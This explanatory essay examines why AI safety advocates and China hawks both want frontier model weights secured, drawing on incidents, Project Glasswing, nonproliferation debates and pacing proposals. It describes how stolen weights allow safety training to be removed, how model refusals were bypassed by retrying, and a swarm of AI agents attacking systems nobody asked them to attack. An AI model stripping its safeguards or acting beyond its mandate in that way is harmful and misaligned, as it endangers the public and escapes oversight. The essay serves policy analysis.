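# Why China hawks and AI safety advocates both want frontier model weights secured, and where their priorities differ

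## What model weights are and who wants them secured

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because these cost the most to build and can do the most harm. In the United States, AI safety advocates and China hawks both want developers to guard weights better. Safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it, while China hawks mainly want the United States to keep an advantage over China. The two groups back many of the same measures, but their different reasons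 lead them to disagree when policymakers must decide whom to keep out, for how long, and what to give up in return.

### From training run to file

A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights, which are also numbers, through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training consists mostly of having the model predict how a passage of text continues, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of words, these shifts teach the model subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and researchers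 can only partly explain what any of them does. A later stage of training, on example answers and on tasks with checkable results, improves the model's skills and also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

Training is expensive because it involves so much repetition. A frontier developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and also pays for data, researchers and failed trial runs. The result is a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the weights as the end product of the whole investment, because a thief who gets the file benefits from the data, chips and research without paying for them. Running the copy still costs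 money, since a model of that size needs a server full of high-end AI chips to answer even one user, and a great many such servers to answer millions.

Most weights are stored in data centres, the specialised buildings that house those chips. In 2025 some were still on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force on protecting American AI labs against foreign states.

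As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, outsiders can do little more than send the model questions. The developer can use separate programs called classifiers to block some questions, such as those about making a pathogen, and can close the account of anyone who abuses the service. A thief can run the model elsewhere without the classifiers, which leaves only the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Because the effects of that training are in the weights, the thief can undo it by using the same procedure to train the model on a fairly small set of examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Thiergart ranked the loss of this safety training well above the loss of intellectual property.

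Researchers want to build weights that resist such changes but have not yet succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper resistance as a key goal for models that anyone can download, and says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst that an altered model could do. Once a copy is stolen, the developer cannot shut it down, correct it, monitor its use or take it back, and the holder can make as many more copies as they have storage for.

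### Theft, open release, distillation and lost know-how

Public discussion often conflates events that need different remedies. One example is the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI incident database entry that has an AI-written summary and does not represent the organisation's official view. It covers two separate events at Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, neither of which gave anyone Claude's weights. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its model, and it accidentally published 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

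Stealing weights means copying the files without permission, which gives the thief the complete model, usually in secret. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that hackers could do this over a network or by gaining physical access to the machines. RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack. The summary on Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* page describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Irregular is an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

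The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Like a thief, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safety training, and nobody can recall the file. Unlike a victim of theft, the developer chooses which model to release, can test it first, and gives it to defenders and researchers as well as to people with bad intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says open-weight models spread power, remove single points of failure and make safety research easier. It also warns that testing them properly means testing them after someone has trained them for harm, which developers seldom do. Chinese companies in particular have adopted open release, and researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) think this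 is narrowing the gap with the United States.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A rival sends the model thousands of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* describes Google's complaint that companies all over the world were doing this to Gemini, its flagship model. Securing the weights does not protect against distillation, because the questions arrive by the same route as those of paying customers. The developer can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, and the rival still needs chips and skill to train the copy.

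Theft of know-how means stealing algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build a model, which developers hold in code, in documents and in people's heads. A thief with only this knowledge must still gather data and run the training, but can skip a good deal of trial and error. Thiergart considers it even harder to protect than weights, since a few lines of code can speed up a rival's research, and adds that it helps attackers sabotage the original developer's work. As an example of weak security, she cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Such theft can also be harder to detect than a two-terabyte transfer, which might set off an alarm, because an idea can fit in an email or leave with a departing employee.

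### Why the two groups want weights secured

Safety advocates worry about what a model could do in the wrong hands. A system that can help an expert design a vaccine or find flaws in software may also help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The developer's filters protect the public only while the developer runs the model, so safety advocates consider protecting the weights a necessary safeguard too. Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3. The standard includes measures to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and to protect the weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic adopted these measures as a precaution because its tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

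China hawks are concerned first with who has the model. They regard frontier AI as a source of military and economic strength, and they want the United States to keep its lead. That lead rests on chips, money and talent that a rival would need years to match, but a spy could copy the resulting weights in an afternoon. Hawks therefore see China's intelligence services as the most important attackers to defend against, and labs that could not withstand them as a national weakness. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, applied that standard in December 2026 when she judged security at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to be well below what it takes to stop "a highly capable nation-state actor like China" (quoted in Mehta).

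"China hawk" and "AI safety advocate" describe concerns, and many people have both. Gekker and colleagues come from RAND, the Hoover Institution, security companies and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They argue that a theft could wipe out a national lead and make the race between developers more reckless. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities, and the top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, so the ranking is better evidence of how compatible the two rationales are than of how large the danger is.

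Safety advocates also have two aims of their own that are easily confused, stopping misuse and easing race pressure. Stopping misuse means keeping dangerous models away from anyone who might do great harm with them, whatever their nationality. Easing race pressure means weakening the incentive to cut safety work because a rival is close behind. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend a few months testing, but it loses those months if a theft gives its nearest competitor the model. If a criminal gang steals a model, the danger of misuse rises but the race hardly changes. If a careful foreign laboratory steals it and keeps every safeguard in place, misuse may not increase at all, but the original developer now has a close competitor. Safety advocates are closest to China hawks when they aim to ease race pressure, since both then want the rival to stay behind, although they may disagree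 about what to do with the lead.

### What is known about actual thefts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in 2026 either, though headlines could misreport several incidents from that year as weight theft.

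The closest case was at Anthropic. On the day in April 2026 when the company announced Claude Mythos, then its most capable model, a handful of people in a private online chat were already using it without permission, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report probably describes the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. Access remained possible for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to a version of Mythos running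 without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content.

Nobody took weights. Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90 minutes of learning of it, but if someone had copied the weights, it could not have contained the copy.

People with permission to hold model weights have leaked them before. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a model Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, online for anyone to download. Within days, the file had spread too widely to be recalled. The case shows that a leak can be irreversible, but it provides little evidence about how well a lab can guard its best model, because LLaMA was modest by present standards and Meta had already given it to many outsiders.

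On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies sit at or just below the middle of RAND's five-step scale of security levels. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its own August report, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The coverage mentions no actual theft.

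A theft of model weights might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only partly reassuring. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that succeeds has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that no criminal has stolen a frontier model and offered it for sale or download, because buyers and users would talk. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. Policymakers therefore have to rely on estimates of what attackers can do and how much they would gain, with no known case to check those estimates against.

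### The decisions a policy has to make

Anyone who sets or judges a weight-security policy faces a series of choices, and the earlier ones shape the later:

1. the goal, which may be to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to anyone or to keep a lead over China, and in the case of a lead, whether to use it to win or to slow down;
2. the attackers to stop, from amateurs to the strongest states, and the level of protection that this takes;
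3. what to protect besides the weights, above all algorithmic insights and the model's outputs;
4. how much time security can buy while anyone can download capable Chinese models;
5. which American models to release openly;
6. how to combine weight security with export controls on chips, the rules that require a government licence before chips go abroad;
7. how much control to give the government over the labs;
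8. whether tighter security would itself make the race with China worse, and what to do if so;
9. how to word a law that serves both goals.

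## Aiming to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading

One possible goal for a weight-security policy is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability away from people who do not yet have it. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI models give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Some people would use them for that purpose.
3. A developer's safeguards hold only while the developer controls the weights.
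4. So anyone who steals the weights of such a model removes the main barrier to using it in an attack.

China has no special place in this argument, because what matters is how recklessly a thief would use or spread the model.

### Evidence for the premises

The evidence that models help attackers is strongest for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. With almost no human guidance, the model also built exploits, the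 programs that turn a flaw into an attack. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing. The institute's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Some experts think Anthropic oversold Mythos. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it is better than other models at finding flaws, and Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sets out the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of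 hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed. This counts against the most alarming forecasts but not against the premise that frontier models have dangerous capabilities, since it means that at least two companies had a model that could help attackers.

The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic took precautions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of similar uncertainty. Both developers were judging what a model could teach someone. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

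Some groups have wanted to cause mass harm but lacked the knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent heavily on anthrax in the 1990s but grew a vaccine strain that is harmless to humans, a mistake that a competent adviser would have caught. The recent cases of attackers using AI involve spies. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, so these cases are evidence that attackers will adopt AI, but weaker evidence of who would use it for mass harm.

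The premise about safeguards has the firmest support. Once a developer no longer controls a model, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, and in tests by AISI this made little difference. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports simulated tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a team at the research group Epoch AI met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser.

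Safeguards can also be too weak while the developer still controls the model. In an update on 22 May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. The main barrier was therefore the list of approved users, which a thief who stole the weights would have bypassed.

The conclusion also depends on the thief having no easier way to get the same capability. Once an open-weight model can do what the stolen one does, a criminal has little reason to steal a lab's weights. So for nonproliferation, the weights that most need guarding are those of models with dangerous capabilities that no open-weight model has yet matched.

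### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had such a model in April 2026 and temporarily limited its spread. Under Project Glasswing, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. These were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Just Security describes the project, and a parallel OpenAI programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, as a head start for defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, calls the approach differential access and urges governments to treat the trend in hacking ability as a national security risk. In October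 2026, Anthropic moved the partners into a larger, three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join.

By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from its public dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a count by a researcher at the security company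 VulnCheck.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | Just under five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

The delay came from human work rather than from the model. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, report it to the maintainers and wait for them to design a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that use AI on their own code can skip most of these steps. Customers of one Anthropic tool, for example, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model.

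The raw totals also overstate the danger. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures whose details it would not release. Still, maintainers had received fewer than one in ten of the findings after nearly five months, so even if half are trivial, most of the others had not been reported to them.

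Restriction also had drawbacks. It made Anthropic's weights a more attractive target for thieves, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed. It also kept the model from most defenders, who lose a week of their head start for each week they cannot use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objected that attackers could by then run a near-frontier Chinese model in private while defenders went without the best American one. A dispute between Anthropic and the US government temporarily made this worse by taking Mythos 5, a later version, offline for about two weeks in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the government then allowed access for roughly 100 vetted American organisations.

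### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

The word nonproliferation comes from nuclear policy, and the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is partly sound. Only a few organisations can build the most capable models at any given time because training takes so many specialised chips, much as enriching uranium takes large, conspicuous plants. A government can therefore focus on a few sites and the people who work there. In both cases, delaying others is useful even if they eventually succeed.

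Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied. A thief who takes uranium leaves the owner with less, so an inventory can reveal the loss. The amount stolen limits how many bombs the thief can make, and a small amount isn't enough for even one. Police can also end the danger by recovering the material. A thief who copies weights leaves the owner's file in place and can make unlimited further copies, so an inventory won't reveal the theft and recovering one copy may not end the danger. A single complete copy gives the thief the whole model, which is a reason to put preventing theft ahead of planning to respond to it.

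The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because AI capabilities get cheaper without any theft. Toner asks the reader to imagine that advances in physics had kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors could at first have watched the enrichment plants, but would eventually have had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because it is so hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. The core techniques for building AI are widely known, so even perfect protection of every American model would not stop a foreign laboratory from training an equivalent one and publishing it.

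### Toner's objection and the adaptation buffer

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that a strict and indefinite nonproliferation regime is the only answer. She mainly criticizes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

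Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the best model can do at the time, and reaching it costs more every year. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, and reproducing it quickly gets cheaper once somebody has achieved it. A capability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be achieved on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their purpose, so a government trying to keep that capability from them permanently would have to watch more people and machines each year, with less and less success. Toner therefore thinks such a regime would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom.

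Some advocates of open-source AI stop there, and Toner criticises them because the danger remains. She proposes treating the time between when a private model first has a capability and when that capability is widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting AI-based defences into common software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, and better detection of outbreaks. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

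Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available. Toner supports limited efforts to do so, including keeping the newest models private for a while. Testing models for the capability can also lengthen the buffer, because finding the danger earlier lets work on defences start sooner.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will succeed. AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already published models better at hacking. Her argument also leaves out the risk that an AI system escapes human control, where she has much less faith in adaptation. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want only to delay open releases by a year or two, protect American models from Chinese theft, and give defenders time, which she regards as close to her own position. On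 this reading, the two sides disagree mostly about how long to delay the spread of capabilities, and both support securing model weights.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers.

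Critics of nonproliferation argue that it tends to expand into three kinds of restriction, because partial measures leave other ways to get the same capabilities. If open-weight models follow closely behind private ones, a government serious about denying access must restrict the open models, then public access to the private ones, and finally what researchers may publish. The critics ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They also recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

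Resilience, by contrast, works wherever the threat comes from. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions are painful, as when teenagers brought down major websites in the early years of the internet. This time, they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want its kind of testing extended to those institutions. They say this seldom happens because resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own.

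The historical comparison is imperfect because the older tools mainly found flaws. Turning a flaw into an attack still took rare skill, which limited the number of attackers. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can also turn flaws into attacks. Defenders may still have the advantage in the long run, but they have less time before unskilled attackers gain this ability.

Guarding weights is a mild measure by the three features, because a developer that locks up its own files does not stop anyone else from publishing or doing research. A duty to guard weights becomes more extraordinary if the government imposes it by emergency order, or if protecting secrets includes limiting where researchers may work or travel. Such limits are among the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to rule in or out. A legislator can therefore accept their case against licensing models and still require companies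 to secure the weights.

### Why the buffer is worth securing

Even if restricting a model only delays the spread of a dangerous capability, the delay is valuable, and theft can cut it short. The delay ends at the earliest of three events: a thief obtains a model with the capability and uses or spreads it, a developer publishes a comparable model, or attackers build their own. Weight security can postpone only the theft. If defenders would otherwise have twelve months before a comparable open release, a theft and leak after two months would take away ten of them, while one after eleven months would take away only one. Security is therefore most valuable in the first weeks after a developer discovers a new dangerous capability, including the period before it announces the model.

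A secret theft does additional harm because defenders do not know that attackers already have the capability. Software companies may keep to a relaxed schedule for fixes that have become urgent, whereas after an open release they would know to hurry.

However, security only delays an attack if nobody uses the extra time to fix flaws. A policy for this goal should therefore combine security with a defence programme. A developer that finds a dangerous capability would tell the government at once, and the people building defences would get early access to the model or its findings. The Glasswing figures suggest that spending money on verifying and fixing flaws would improve safety more than spending it on finding them even faster.

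China hawks don't need to ask for this much, because a lead over China is worth the same to them whether or not American hospitals update their software. Many of the repairs protect everyone, including Chinese companies that run the same open-source programs. A law written only to preserve the lead could leave out the defensive measures, and would then do little against misuse.

### How a failure would show

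Failure would become visible once the buffer ended, when attackers had the new capability and defences had not improved. For hacking, one buffer has arguably ended already. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and that the company acknowledged it could not control the model's use after release. The release came a little under five months after the launch of Glasswing. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived.

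GLM-5.3 still trails the best private models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. But that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

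*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that used GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox versions released in September and October. Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes before the corrected browser reaches users, and the model used that code to work out how to attack people who did not yet have the fixes. It succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 of computing each once the researchers had built their setup. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent. Firefox had been thoroughly searched for flaws with Mythos Preview only months earlier, but finding and fixing them was not enough, because the fixes reached users too slowly and showed attackers where to look. The researchers did not run the same test on versions from before Glasswing, so the result cannot show how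 much harder Firefox had become to attack.

Real-world damage is a slower and noisier measure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little changed in the first month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this, though nervously. He wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected those who run large digital products, and he distinguished technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure going down.

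Outages and thefts have many causes, so a legislature would do better to choose other measures when a buffer begins and record their starting values. For hacking, these could be the share of reported serious flaws that maintainers have fixed, the number of days a published fix takes to reach users' machines, and the share of hospitals and power companies that have had their systems tested with the new kind of model. For biology, they could be the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, the size of protective-equipment stocks, and the time it takes to detect an outbreak. The policy has failed if those numbers have barely improved by the time a comparable model is free to download, even if nobody stole the weights.

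## Aiming to keep a lead, either to win or to slow down

A weight-security policy can also aim to keep the United States ahead of China. Theft by a Chinese laboratory is the main danger to this goal, though not to nonproliferation. Both hawks and the safety advocates who worry about race pressure want to prevent such theft, so they have little to disagree about until someone proposes using part of the lead to slow down.

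### The lead as national power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for protecting the American lead in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow, and thought a lead of even a few months in building it could bring a decisive military advantage. He complained that the labs nevertheless compared their security with that of other technology startups rather than defence projects.

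Aschenbrenner was most afraid of losing a model that could do AI research itself. Stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have done little for China, he wrote. A thief who steals an ordinary model catches up, but the original developer is still better at research and can pull ahead again with its next model. A stolen automated researcher also speeds up the thief's own research, so the developer may never regain its lead. No such model existed in 2024. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of frontier developers.

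In 2025, when experts put the American lead at 7 to 10 months, researchers from IAPS made a similar case in The Cipher Brief. Their article, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, identifies unreleased models that companies use internally as the main target, since these are the most advanced and include the ones that speed up research. The researchers expect China to use a stolen model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in American infrastructure. Chinese developers could also distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips, which would weaken American export controls, and sell those models at prices American companies could not match. The researchers compare this to the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which the US Justice Department accused in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research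 costs.

Members of Congress from both parties have adopted the argument. In June 2025 the leaders of the House committee on China backed a bill that would direct the National Security Agency to write a security playbook for advanced AI. A press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), quotes both. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, said that "the U.S. must win the AI race", and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, wanted the country to stay "several steps ahead". Neither man said in his statement how large a lead would be enough or what the country should do with it.

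Security also slows a lab down, but Aschenbrenner argued that a country is better off progressing at 90% of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed while losing them all. But a company that slows down by 10% could lose customers to domestic rivals that don't, so he concluded that companies acting alone would protect their models less than the national interest requires. This gives hawks a reason to support binding rules even if they usually distrust regulation.

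Hawks disagree about what winning would mean. Aschenbrenner described a contest that whoever first builds superintelligence might win permanently. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says there is no finish line and predicts a continuing struggle for advantage. This disagreement affects how much of a lead anyone would give up. People who expect a decisive win will resist delay most strongly just before it, when the models are most powerful and safety advocates most want time to test them. Those who expect a long contest can more easily accept a delay of a few months, if the country can recover the lost ground.

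### The same lead as time for safety work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the safety argument for keeping a lead in a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it might spend six months of that making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, the United States would have no good options, because it would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it.

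Amodei also distinguished between a country staying ahead by speeding itself up, which leaves less time for care, and staying ahead by holding its rival back, which leaves more. He was defending export controls on chips, but securing model weights also holds a rival back. It widens the gap without requiring anyone to build more dangerous models sooner, so a safety advocate who dislikes the race can still support it.

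Aschenbrenner also used the safety argument. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, but a lead of one or two months would give it none. Anthropic's paper adds that a close race may also lead governments to avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post published on 6 December, argues that weak security undermines American developers' frequent justification for racing ahead, the need to beat China. If Chinese spies can steal an automated researcher as soon as it exists, both countries will have one, and the American labs will have "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". (Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match those its developers intend.) Harjas concludes that the United States should not let its labs push the frontier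 until they can keep out state hackers. As evidence of weak security, he cites a July break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, a security startup that took over two employee accounts. The break-in shows that outsiders could get into the company, but not that they could have copied the weights.

Aschenbrenner had foreseen the same choice. A country that reached the edge of superintelligence without adequate security would have to press on and share the result with China, or wait for the security work and risk its lead. He wanted a crash programme so that it would not have to choose. Harjas would accept the wait, but a hawk who expects China to use it to overtake the United States would not. Both have reason to support early spending on security, because protection against states takes years to build and every month of preparation shortens the eventual wait.

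### Amodei's pacing proposal

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of buying time. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

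In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

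He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also claimed that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

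On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made the idea more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and government power to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei still rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

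### What the waits would cost

The table gives a simplified example of how quickly such waits could use up a lead. It assumes that the United States is seven months ahead of China, that the two countries otherwise progress at the same speed, and that American research stops completely during each wait while Chinese research continues. It counts 30 days as a month.

| Waits completed | Lead left after 60-day waits | Lead left after 90-day waits |
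|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| One | 5 months | 4 months |
| Two | 3 months | 1 month |
| Three | 1 month | China 2 months ahead |
| Four | China 1 month ahead | China 5 months ahead |

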